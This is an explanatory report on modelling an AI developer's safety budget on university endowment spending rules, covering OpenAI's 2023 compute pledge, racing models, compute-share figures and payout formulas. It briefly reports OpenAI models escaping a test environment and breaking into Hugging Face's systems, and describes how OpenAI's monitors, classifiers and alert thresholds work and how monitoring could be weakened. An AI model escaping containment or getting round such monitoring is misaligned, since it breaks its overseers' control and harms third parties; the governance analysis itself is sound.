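# Endowment Spending Rules as a Model for Protecting an AI Developer's Safety Budget

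## What would it mean to endow AI safety research?

An endowment is a fund that donors give for a lasting purpose, and from which the holder may spend only a limited amount each year. Universities, museums and charitable foundations use endowments to pay for professorships, collections and grants long after the donors have died. AI developers, the companies that train the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, instead pay for safety research from their general budget, where it competes with capability research, which aims to make models more powerful. When a rival pulls ahead, a developer has an obvious reason to move people and computing power from safety to capabilities.

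Endowing safety research would mean giving it its own fund, with a limited annual payout and capital that the company could not divert when competition intensified. This is an analogy with university endowments, and no developer is known to have tried it. A design that suits old universities may not suit a young company with close competitors.

### A fund of $100 million

If a fund of $100 million pays out $5 million a year, the $100 million is the principal, or corpus, and the $5 million is the payout. The payout rate is 5 percent. The spending rule is the formula the trustees use to calculate the payout.

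Suppose the investments earn 8 percent in the first year. The fund gains $8 million, pays out $5 million and ends the year with $103 million. If the things it pays for now cost 3 percent more than a year ago, the fund can buy as much as before, so its real value has not changed. If they cost 10 percent more, the fund would need $110 million to buy as much as before, so it has lost about 6 percent of its real value even though its balance has grown.

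Now suppose the investments lose 20 percent instead, leaving $75 million after the payout. The trustees can keep paying $5 million, which is now 6.7 percent of the fund and runs down the principal, or they can stick to 5 percent and pay $3.75 million, which protects the principal but cuts the researchers' income by a quarter. *Spending Like You'll Live Forever* (2021), from the wealth manager Elm Wealth, borrows the Harvard economist John Campbell's definition of an endowment as "a promise of vigorous immortality". It takes this to mean that trustees should neither exhaust the capital in a generation nor hoard it until nothing gets done.

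This arithmetic does not protect the fund from its owner. Ring-fencing money means separating it so that nobody can move it to another use, which depends on law and control, not on the size of the account. If a company put $100 million in an account marked "safety", the money would not be ring-fenced, because the directors who chose the label could remove it. Such an account is a board-designated fund, or quasi-endowment, which an institution sets aside and can release by its own decision. It may look just like an endowment, with a spending rule and an investment committee, but the board can still take the money back.

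### What a safety budget consists of

A developer's safety budget is the money, staff and computing power ("compute") that it gives to research on making its models safe. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, a paper for the Technology Policy Institute, Scott Wallsten (2026) identifies at least four meanings of "safety": getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, testing them for dangerous capabilities, making deployed systems reliable, and designing institutions to govern AI. A developer's safety teams mostly do technical work, and the developer decides which projects count as safety research.

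An endowment could cover salaries more easily than the rest of a safety budget. Compute is harder, since a team inside a developer normally gets an allotment of the company's own chips rather than buying them. Access to unreleased models is not for sale at all. A researcher who wants to know whether the next model deceives its testers needs that model before its public release, and often needs to examine its inner workings. No endowment could secure that access without the developer's consent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to place independent evaluators inside the company with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

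Few public figures exist on the size of safety budgets. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This estimate is self-reported and covers only one week. Anthropic also cautioned that the compute figure does not represent the whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training frontier models, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported. A safety share, meaning safety research's percentage of some total, is therefore hard to interpret unless the total is specified, since a company that spends 6 percent of its research compute on safety could have a much larger percentage of its research staff working on it.

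In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports for the research group Epoch AI that computing power and the infrastructure around it cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $5 million payout from the example would cover a little over an hour. Much of the spending presumably goes on serving customers rather than on research, but the example fund is still plainly too small to be realistic.

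Executives normally set the safety budget when they divide staff and compute among teams, and a board of directors oversees them. The front pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a public share offering, describe an elaborate form of this oversight. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. As a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. These rules affect who decides and what they must weigh, but the duty to balance interests doesn't specify an amount for safety. A safety team could lose half its compute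 under such a charter without anyone having clearly broken a rule. Public promises add some protection, but when OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to safety work in 2023, the people who had made the pledge still controlled whether to fulfill it.

### The case for endowing it

The case for an endowment is that predictable funding lets researchers take on longer projects. A team that must win its budget again every year will lean towards projects that show results before the next round of planning. If it knows roughly what it will have for the next five years, it can take on a problem that needs five years, hire people for that whole period, and keep them when a competitor offers them a job.

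The argument for an endowment is strongest when a safety team has unwelcome results. Suppose the team finds that the company's next flagship model is not fit for release. The executives who lose a launch also set the team's budget a few months later, or work near the people who do. This matters even if nobody makes a threat, because everyone knows who approves the money. With an endowment, the team's income for next year would not depend on how executives received this year's report.

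Wallsten has published the closest thing to a detailed plan, though it is for an institute outside the companies. Frontier developers would put up most of a $250 million endowment, which would pay out about $12 million a year, or 4.8 percent, to support roughly fourteen resident scholars of AI governance. The money would sit in an irrevocable trust, so donors could never reclaim it. They would also get no board seats and no veto, and the trustees' terms would be staggered so that no one could replace them all at once. Wallsten argues that companies have leverage over research for as long as they keep funding it, and that an endowment would prevent them from the start from steering the research, withdrawing support or retaliating over findings they disliked.

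Wallsten argues that developers would agree to this because they face a collective-action problem. Each faces competitive pressure to weaken its safety commitments, yet all of them lose if a preventable failure leads governments to overreact or the public to give up on the technology. Credible independent research helps every company, but no single company can produce it because nobody would believe it was independent.

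The argument about leverage also applies to a developer's own safety team, if anything more strongly, since an employer has more ways to pressure a researcher than a donor has. But Wallsten designed the institute to study companies and governments without proprietary models, training data or large computers, so it needs little besides money. A safety team needs the models themselves, and an endowment could pay a researcher's salary for thirty years without providing access to them.

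A safety research group can also close or lose its original mission for reasons other than money. Wallsten recounts how Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute, an influential group in AI governance, in April 2024, while it still had funding. In Wallsten's view, the reason was that a centre with outside money and a bigger public profile than its host department did not fit the way Oxford runs departments. The US AI Safety Institute was short of money, with a budget of $10 million, but it ended in its original form because a new administration changed its name and mission in June 2025. An endowment might have helped with that shortage, but it would not have kept the Oxford institute open.

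### Four features that come apart

An endowment combines at least four features, and a developer could adopt some of them without the rest.

1. **A yearly draw set by formula.** The team does not have to win an argument to get next year's money, and its managers do not have to lose one. A formula needs no fund behind it. A company could just as well commit a percentage of its revenue or of its compute.

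2. **A principal kept whole in real terms.** The trustees spend only what the fund can earn over and above rising costs. This makes an endowment expensive, since someone has to lock up $100 million in order to spend $5 million. It also raises the question of which costs to count. Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for the whole of 2023, against an annual rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. A fund that had merely kept up with consumer prices over those years would have shrunk more than eightyfold relative to the company around it.

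3. **An unlimited life.** The economist James Tobin, whom Elm Wealth quotes, described the trustees of an endowed institution as "guardians of the future against the claims of the present", who should give the welfare of later generations the same weight as that of their own. Elm Wealth doubts that any real institution should go quite that far. The doubt seems stronger for AI safety, where the research may matter most in the next few years. Wallsten hedges here too, and wants an endowment that could last in perpetuity for an institute that somebody could still wind up if it stopped being useful.

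4. **Legal separation from whoever wants the money.** Someone other than the company's managers holds the fund, and the managers cannot get it back by changing their minds. Separation is seldom complete. Wallsten warns that founders have most influence at the moment of creation, when they choose the first board and write the mandate, and that these choices outlast any later declaration of independence.

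Many arrangements have only some of these features. A spend-down fund, which aims to use up its principal by a set date, can follow a formula and sit in a separate trust, but it has neither a permanent principal nor an unlimited life. A board-designated fund can have a formula, an intact principal and no end date, but still lack legal separation. The hope that a team could plan ahead depends mostly on the formula, and the hope that it could speak freely depends mostly on the separation. Neither obviously requires a fund that lasts forever.

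An AI developer differs most from a university in the separation between the donor and the people who benefit. A donor who endows a chair of Greek does not usually compete with the professor for the same money. A developer that endowed its own safety research would be the donor, the employer of the people who benefit, and the party most tempted to take the money back.

### Whether any developer has done it

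As of early December 2026, no developer is known to have endowed its own safety research, though developers do fund safety researchers elsewhere. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies have backed the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which dates from October 2023 and has a little over $10 million for independent research. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gives grants on a far larger scale. But grants run out, and the next round can depend on the fortunes of the companies being studied. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant, and *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies listing their shares.

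The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is the closest a developer has come to endowing safety research with a fund of its own. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on October 18, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval, with a further 2 percent at the board's discretion for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so the opening stake would be worth nearly $50 billion on paper. A 5 percent annual payout would be about $2.5 billion.

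The fund is not an endowment in the sense that matters here, though. A formula governs how shares may go in, but Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, found two days after the announcement that the AI companies had not settled how their giving plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. The principal consists of Anthropic's own shares, which would presumably lose value just when the company was falling behind its rivals and the pressure on its safety budget was greatest. Anthropic also wholly owns the fund, which it set up as a company rather than a tax-exempt charity because it wanted room to adjust how it gives.

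Anthropic keeps its safety research, including interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), in the main company rather than paying for it through the fund, because it says the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. That is a reasonable argument against needing an endowment for safety work that also helps sell products, since a company will often pay for such work. But when money gets tight, the argument does not protect safety work that delays a product or helps no product at all.

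## How does competitive pressure reach a developer's safety budget?

The best-documented case is OpenAI, which in 2023 pledged a fifth of its compute to safety work. The company never announced that it was withdrawing the pledge, but the team that expected the compute kept getting less than it asked for, and OpenAI disbanded the team within a year.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend). The plan depended on compute because the team meant to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a vast scale to do much of the remaining work. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve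 the problem and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Leike called this "not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023).

The size of the pledge was unclear, though. "Secured to date" most naturally means the computing power that OpenAI owned or had under contract in July 2023, but the announcement gave no figure for it. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", so its readers could easily take the pledge to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would acquire over four years. The schedule was also unclear, even inside the company. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. One of them said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent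 in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

At a fast-growing company these readings are very far apart. You estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is roughly tripling every year. Suppose that its compute grows at that pace too, starting from 100 units in the first year:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute in year 4 |
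|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the company has | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 level, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.7% |
| 5% of the July 2023 level, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 1% of the July 2023 level for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0.6% |

The most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge totals 800 units and the least generous totals 20. On any reading that fixes the base in 2023, OpenAI could keep its pledge in the fourth year with less than 1 percent of its compute. The growth rate is a rough assumption, but a somewhat slower one would not change these results much.

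According to Kahn's sources, the team never got a separate allocation. It got a share of the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter, and that share never came close to 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. The four-year pledge therefore had to hold through sixteen rounds of budgeting, and no rule favored it in any of them. Between rounds, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, which is extra capacity for new projects, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn.

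In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted with other directors to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work at OpenAI. Kahn's sources described Sutskever as the only person on the team with enough standing to win an argument about compute. Five of them said that access got worse after these events, but another said that the team had been short of compute from the start. This disagreement matters for anyone designing a protection. If the five are right, the budget depended on one person's standing with management and suffered when he fell out with the chief executive, whereas the other source's account implies that the budget was short even while a co-founder on the board was defending it.

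OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024. Leike resigned two days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The company then told the rest of the team, which had numbered about 25, that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs. The team had published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had blocked their more ambitious ideas.

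The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. But OpenAI had told US senators in a letter in the summer of 2024 that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team, and that it was still keeping the pledge.

The 2023 announcement supports part of this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the compute for "superintelligence alignment", and it described its work on the safety of current models, such as preventing misuse and bias, as additional. The letter replaced that phrase with the broader "AI safety", which lets far more projects count. No one can yet prove that OpenAI has broken the pledge, because the four years end in July 2027. A share of 1 or 2 percent in the early years fits the back-loaded schedule that Kahn's source described, although The New Yorker's figure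 and the pledge may be percentages of different totals.

These ambiguities did more damage because no one other than OpenAI held the compute or had the right to demand it. OpenAI made the promise in a blog post that also advertised jobs, and it appointed no one to check the numbers. The only way the team could penalize OpenAI was to resign. The researchers who knew the numbers had reason to keep quiet, since OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

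It is less certain how much of this was due to competition. Leike's complaint about products suggests competition played a part, since OpenAI was trying to stay ahead in a market it had largely created. Sutskever's vote against Altman probably contributed too. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by describing a different approach to research, with much more emphasis on testing the models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones. Perhaps some of the compute went elsewhere because managers had come to doubt the team's approach. A protected budget would have shielded the team from that judgment, sound or not, as well as from the market.

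### Why a rival's progress makes caution expensive

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the competitive part of the problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

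Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The leader chooses some level of safety *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). It could instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and then it can expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Overtaking pays when

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

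The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is large enough. Suppose *e* is 0.5. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40 percent risk of disaster. If the follower closes the gap to 0.1, the leader cuts safety to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. The leading team makes this cut because extra caution would tempt the follower to overtake with even less safety, not because anyone on the team has become more reckless or changed their mind about the danger.

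Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams and greater enmity can raise the risk. More surprisingly, the risk also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know its rival's position has some reason to take precautions, in case it is far ahead. AI developers today have a fairly good idea of where they stand, because public benchmarks rank their models within days of a release.

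The model is exaggerated in at least two ways. It assumes one race with one prize, but developers release new AI models every few months and several developers can prosper at once. It also treats every precaution as a delay, although some safety research makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The formula can't be used to estimate actual probabilities, but the pressure on a real safety budget still depends on the size of the lead, so a developer may cut the budget even if its own finances and beliefs haven't changed.

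*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a model of the trade-off between speed and safety by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), and also considers customers. The lab it describes divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers, so extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each one arrives but makes customers wait longer for better services. The dates of new capabilities stay the same if the compute comes from serving customers instead.

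If customers stand to gain a great deal when the period of rapid progress ends, taking compute for safety work from what they use now hurts them less than taking it from capability research, which would delay that gain. If they stand to gain less, it makes sense to draw on capability research as well. In Gan's baseline, moving some of customers' compute to safety work, mostly early on, lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a more optimistic starting assumption. These results depend heavily on how Gan sets up the model, and the starting probabilities are assumptions rather than forecasts.

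In Gan's model, a regulator limits how much customers may lose and how long capability research may be delayed. A developer that decides for itself will be reluctant to take compute from either. Compute for customers brings in revenue this quarter, and compute for capability research helps determine whether the next model beats the competition. Safety research often does neither within the period over which executives are judged, so it is the easiest of the three to leave short of compute.

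Managers in other industries say they would do much the same. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80 percent of survey respondents said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research and development, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project to meet a target, even if the delay cost the company some value. Accounting rules make research cuts tempting because a company generally has to count research spending as a cost straight away. A dollar cut from research therefore adds a dollar to this quarter's profit before tax, while the resulting loss shows up years later and may be impossible to trace.

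The survey measured what executives said they would do, and it took place long before anyone had a frontier AI budget to cut. Earnings targets also matter less, for now, to companies that are still losing money. OpenAI has said it doesn't expect a profit before 2030, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and its executives have had to worry more about launches and growth. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving toward public listings, after which investors will compare their results with expectations every quarter. This could add pressure to meet earnings targets to the competitive pressure the companies already face.

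A developer can slow down even when its main competitor does not. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic, its closest rival, said at about the same time that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety, but OpenAI's pause suggests that this may be too pessimistic.

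The circumstances were unusual, however. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, an unreleased OpenAI model did so well in tests that the company could not rule out a critical level of cyber risk. These events gave OpenAI's executives an immediate reason to spend on safety, which long-term research teams can seldom give them. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted.

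### Anthropic's 6 percent

Developers publish so little about their safety budgets that it's hard to tell from the figures how competition affects them. The closest thing to a current figure is Anthropic's estimate that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety during one week in July 2026. Anthropic left out work that advances both capabilities and safety, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the models that screen Claude's conversations for misuse. It therefore calls the estimate conservative, IT之家 reported.

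Leaving out the mixed work seems right, since a developer that wanted a higher number could otherwise find some safety benefit in almost anything. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a similar rule for the disclosures they want companies to publish, which would count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They concede that the line is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. A strict rule may also exclude some research that is useful for safety, because training a model to follow instructions better can make it both safer and more capable.

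Press reports disagree about what a second number from the same week, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes reported that AI-driven work made up 12 percent of all research and development compute, in which case the number would not measure safety's share of anything. According to IT之家, it was safety's share of the compute used for research and development carried out by AI. If IT之家 is right, safety had about twice as large a share of the automated work as of the whole, which would be encouraging as automation spreads.

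An invented example from Dean and Larsen shows how much the choice of total can matter. In it, 64 percent of a company's compute goes to capability research, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to safeguard classifiers, while most of the remainder serves customers or sits idle. If all of the "other research" is safety research, it takes 4 percent of the company's total compute but about 6 percent of its research compute. If the company added the classifiers, it could say that 8 percent of its total compute went to safety. All three figures would accurately describe the same use of compute. For the same reason, Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute doesn't show that it treats safety three or more times as well as OpenAI did when Superalignment reportedly got 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute.

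One week is also very short. A large training run could temporarily lower the share, and a burst of testing before a launch could raise it. Anthropic chose the week and published the result two months later, and outsiders cannot tell whether that week was typical. Above all, a single measurement can't show how the budget responds to competition. That would take a series of figures from before and after a rival's big release, preferably from several developers that measured safety in the same way.

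Anthropic tracks how it allocates compute because the allocation shows where a developer is putting its effort and how that changes over time. It also considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) quotes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes for now, and a fair comparison between companies would still need a common method and independent checks. In the post that presented the figures, Anthropic said it would expect them to shift if developers coordinated to slow down. It did not say whether the share of compute used for safety would rise or fall, but the remark suggests that the present division of compute is partly a result of competition between developers.

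### Research and running costs

OpenAI's new monitoring system uses a lot of compute for safety but doesn't fund research. It covers all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and every use of the more powerful Astra model. Automated monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and classifiers check its internal state. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the problem in that time. The company estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute (the compute used to run models rather than train them) being monitored. It says it will not pass the cost on to customers.

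This 20 percent is compute added on top of the inference that the system monitors, and it is unrelated to the 20 percent that OpenAI pledged in 2023. If the monitored inference took up a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring would use 2 percent of the total; if it took up half, monitoring would use 10 percent. But OpenAI now reads its pledge as covering safety efforts across the company, so it could presumably count the compute used for monitoring toward the pledge and fulfill it without giving its long-term researchers any more chips.

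Competition affects spending on monitoring and spending on safety research differently. The cost of monitoring rises and falls with the work it covers. As long as OpenAI keeps its rule, nobody there can use Astra without paying for the monitor, so a manager in a hurry can't skip it for a quarter. Research isn't tied to daily operations in this way. If a company halves its compute for research on controlling future models, its present models run as well as before, and perhaps a little faster because more chips are available. The harm comes later, when the company needs a method that nobody has had the compute to develop.

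Competition can also weaken monitoring. A developer that wanted to save money could use cheaper monitors, exempt some of its models or raise the threshold for an alert, and it could describe each change as more efficient. The saving would be tempting because the overhead falls on the models that matter most competitively. OpenAI has not said what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if that share shrank.

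## How does an endowment spend every year without using itself up?

Trustees have to set an endowment's payout without knowing what its investments will earn in the long run, and the people who depend on the payout can't easily absorb a sharp cut after a bad market year. Spending rules differ in how they handle these two problems.

### Fairness between generations

Trustees still start from the account in *What Is Permanent Endowment Income?* (Tobin, 1974). Tobin assumed that a university like Yale would exist forever, and that its trustees therefore wanted to know "the rate of consumption from endowment which can be sustained indefinitely". At that rate, the fund can keep supporting everything it supports today. If the trustees spend more, their successors will have to cut some of what it supports. If they spend less, today's students and researchers get less so that later ones can have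 more.

This standard applies to the university's existing fund and the activities that fund already pays for. It does not cover a new department, which would need a new gift.

*Portfolio Choice with Sustainable Spending* (Campbell and Sigalov, 2020) describes the same limit as a promise to donors. A donor who wants quick results can give money for immediate use, while a gift to the endowment commits the university to an activity permanently. The paper also warns that a fund that keeps growing can attract unwelcome attention and even taxes. In 2017 Congress imposed a tax on private universities with more than $500,000 in assets per student.

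### Four formulas

Trustees choose their own formula, within legal limits on spending. In the formulas below, *X*ₜ is the fund's value at the start of year *t*, *S*ₜ is that year's payout, α is the target payout rate and π is the inflation rate.

The simplest rule pays a fixed percentage of the fund's current value:

*S*ₜ = α*X*ₜ

A fund that follows this rule can never reach zero, because it pays out only a percentage of what remains. If a fund that paid out 5 percent a year earned nothing, each dollar would pay 5 cents in the first year and 4.75 cents in the second, and half the dollar would remain after 13 years. The drawback is that the payout moves one for one with the markets.

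A moving average softens those movements. With three yearly values, the formula is

*S*ₜ = α(*X*ₜ + *X*ₜ₋₁ + *X*ₜ₋₂)/3

Trustees usually average the endowment's last twelve quarterly values. *Endowment Spending Policy Often Overlooked but Critical to Long Term Success* (2022), published by AGB, an association of university governing boards, reports that 74 percent of the institutions in a 2021 survey used this method.

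Other trustees start from last year's payout and add inflation:

*S*ₜ = (1 + π)*S*ₜ₋₁

Garland, in *A Cash-Flow Focus for Endowments and Trusts*, calls the general form of this rule "Anchor & Pointer". The trustees pick a starting dollar amount (the anchor) and its growth rate (the pointer). Researchers funded this way would know next year's income almost to the dollar. But the formula contains no *X*, so a fall in the fund's value doesn't change the payout. Some trustees therefore add a cap and a floor, and adjust the payout if it rises above, say, 5 percent of the fund or drops below 3 percent.

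The last rule mixes the stability of an inflation rule with some response to the fund's value. Stanford introduced it and Yale uses a well-known version, with 80 percent of the weight on last year's payout. A simple form is

*S*ₜ = 0.8(1 + π)*S*ₜ₋₁ + 0.2α*X*ₜ

*Endowment Spending Rules* (Avery, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes two differences in Yale's own policy. Yale adjusts the whole sum for inflation, not only the first part, and it uses the fund's value at the start of the previous year, so a crash doesn't affect the payout until a year later. According to Elm Wealth, Yale also keeps the payout between 4.0 and 6.5 percent of that earlier value, adjusted for inflation. Avery and colleagues inferred from the tax filings of 155 private colleges that most smoothed their payouts less than Yale. A mix with an average weight of 53 percent on last year's payout came close to reproducing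 what happened to these colleges' endowments.

Trustees sometimes change a spending rule after adopting it. Avery and colleagues cite an earlier study of colleges' survey answers from 2003 to 2011, in which only half of the colleges kept a single rule throughout. In an average year, a quarter of the colleges reported a new method or target rate. A spending formula gives a research team a predictable income only if whoever controls the fund is unwilling or unable to change the formula.

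### What colleges pay out

American colleges paid out an average of 4.9 percent of their endowments in the year to June 2025, up from 4.8 percent the year before. The source is the latest NACUBO-Commonfund study, an annual survey by the association of college business officers and an investment firm. The colleges withdrew a total of $33.4 billion, nearly 11 percent more than in the previous year. About 5 percent of that money was special appropriations on top of the normal spending policy, so some boards took more than their formulas provided for even though markets were rising.

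Most spending targets are at or just below 5 percent. Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices FY 2025* (2026) covers 195 institutions whose spending rules use market value. Of these, 45 percent had a target of exactly 5 percent, 46 percent had a target of at least 4 percent but less than 5, and about 6 percent had a target above 5.

Even over the past decade, a good one for investors, a college with average returns and an average payout would barely have kept up with prices without new gifts. ThinkAdvisor's *Endowments Had Stable Returns, Boosted Spending in FY25* (2026) reports that the 657 participants in the NACUBO study earned an average of 7.7 percent a year over that decade. After a payout of 4.9 percent, that leaves 2.8 percent a year to cover rising costs, and US consumer prices rose by about 3 percent a year over the same period.

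### A 25 percent loss

Suppose a $10 billion fund has been paying out 5 percent, or $500 million a year, and then loses a quarter of its value. It is now worth $7.5 billion, and inflation is 3 percent. The rules lead to very different payouts:

- The fixed percentage gives 5 percent of $7.5 billion, which is $375 million.
- The three-year average still includes two years at $10 billion. The average is $9.17 billion and the payout is $458 million.
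- The 80/20 mix gives $412 million from last year's payout and $75 million from the fund's new value, or $487 million in total.
- The inflation rule gives $515 million, as if nothing had happened.

A safety team on the first rule would have to cut its budget by a quarter at once, while a team on the mix would lose less than 3 percent before inflation. Under Yale's version of the mix, which uses an earlier market value, the payout would rise to $515 million in the first year.

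Keeping the payout stable after a crash takes a larger share of the fund. The $487 million is 6.5 percent of what remains, and the $515 million is 6.9 percent. To see the effect over time, suppose the fund earns a steady 8 percent a year after the crash and makes its payout at the end of each year. That return is just enough to cover a 5 percent payout and 3 percent inflation.

| Rule | First payout after the loss | Fifth payout | Fund after five years |
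|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage | $375 million | $422 million | $8.69 billion |
| Three-year average | $458 million | $404 million | $8.59 billion |
| 80/20 mix | $487 million | $465 million | $8.24 billion |
| Last year plus inflation | $515 million | $580 million | $7.83 billion |

The three-year average mostly postpones the cut. Its payout drops to $419 million in the second year and $383 million in the third, by which time it is below the fixed percentage's payout. The 80/20 mix spreads the cut over much longer. Over five years it pays out $377 million more than the fixed percentage, and the fund ends up $457 million smaller because it also loses the return that money would have earned. From the tenth year on, the mix pays less than the fixed percentage. Smoothing therefore moves money from later researchers to present ones, which Tobin wanted trustees to avoid.

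With the inflation rule, the payout keeps growing by 3 percent a year from a level that the smaller fund can't support. The money runs out in the 28th year, even though the investments never have another bad year.

Dybvig (1998), in *Using Asset Allocation to Protect Spending*, tested smoothing on post-war American data for a fund split equally between large-company shares and government bonds. Using a five-year average reduced the typical yearly change in spending but barely changed its long rises and falls. Dybvig warned that a slump longer than any in the data could leave a fund paying out far above its target rate and eroding its capital.

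The Ford Foundation came close to this outcome in the 1970s. It largely kept up its spending in dollars while the market fell, and in 1974 it spent 14.4 percent of its shrunken capital. Laurence Siegel, the foundation's former research director, writes in the foreword to Garland's study that the trustees almost decided to spend the rest and close. Severe cuts under a new president, Franklin Thomas, saved the foundation.

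Perhaps trustees shouldn't smooth spending much. *Dynamic spending and portfolio decisions with a soft social norm* (Mork, Harang and colleagues, 2022) models a fund whose owners find it especially painful to spend less than a certain level. In the model, the best response to a loss is usually to cut spending by a larger percentage than the fund lost, so that the fund can rebuild before spending gets near the painful level. Smoothing helps mainly when spending is already close to that level or a little below it.

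Real universities seem to have some of this caution. Brown, Dimmock, Kang and Weisbenner studied how universities respond to financial shocks and found that after losses, many endowments paid out less than their own smoothing rules implied. This protects the principal, but a department that had counted on the smoothed payout loses money just when the rule was supposed to help it.

### Why preserving the principal "on average" can fail

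An endowment can lose nearly all its real value even if it passes the usual test, which is that its payout rate be lower than its average return after inflation. Dybvig gave the example of a fund whose average return is 10 percent a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the returns vary from year to year) of 30 percent. Inflation is 3 percent and the fund pays out 4.5 percent. On average it should grow by 10 − 3 − 4.5 = 2.5 percent a year in real terms, but over a long enough period its real value is almost certain to approach zero.

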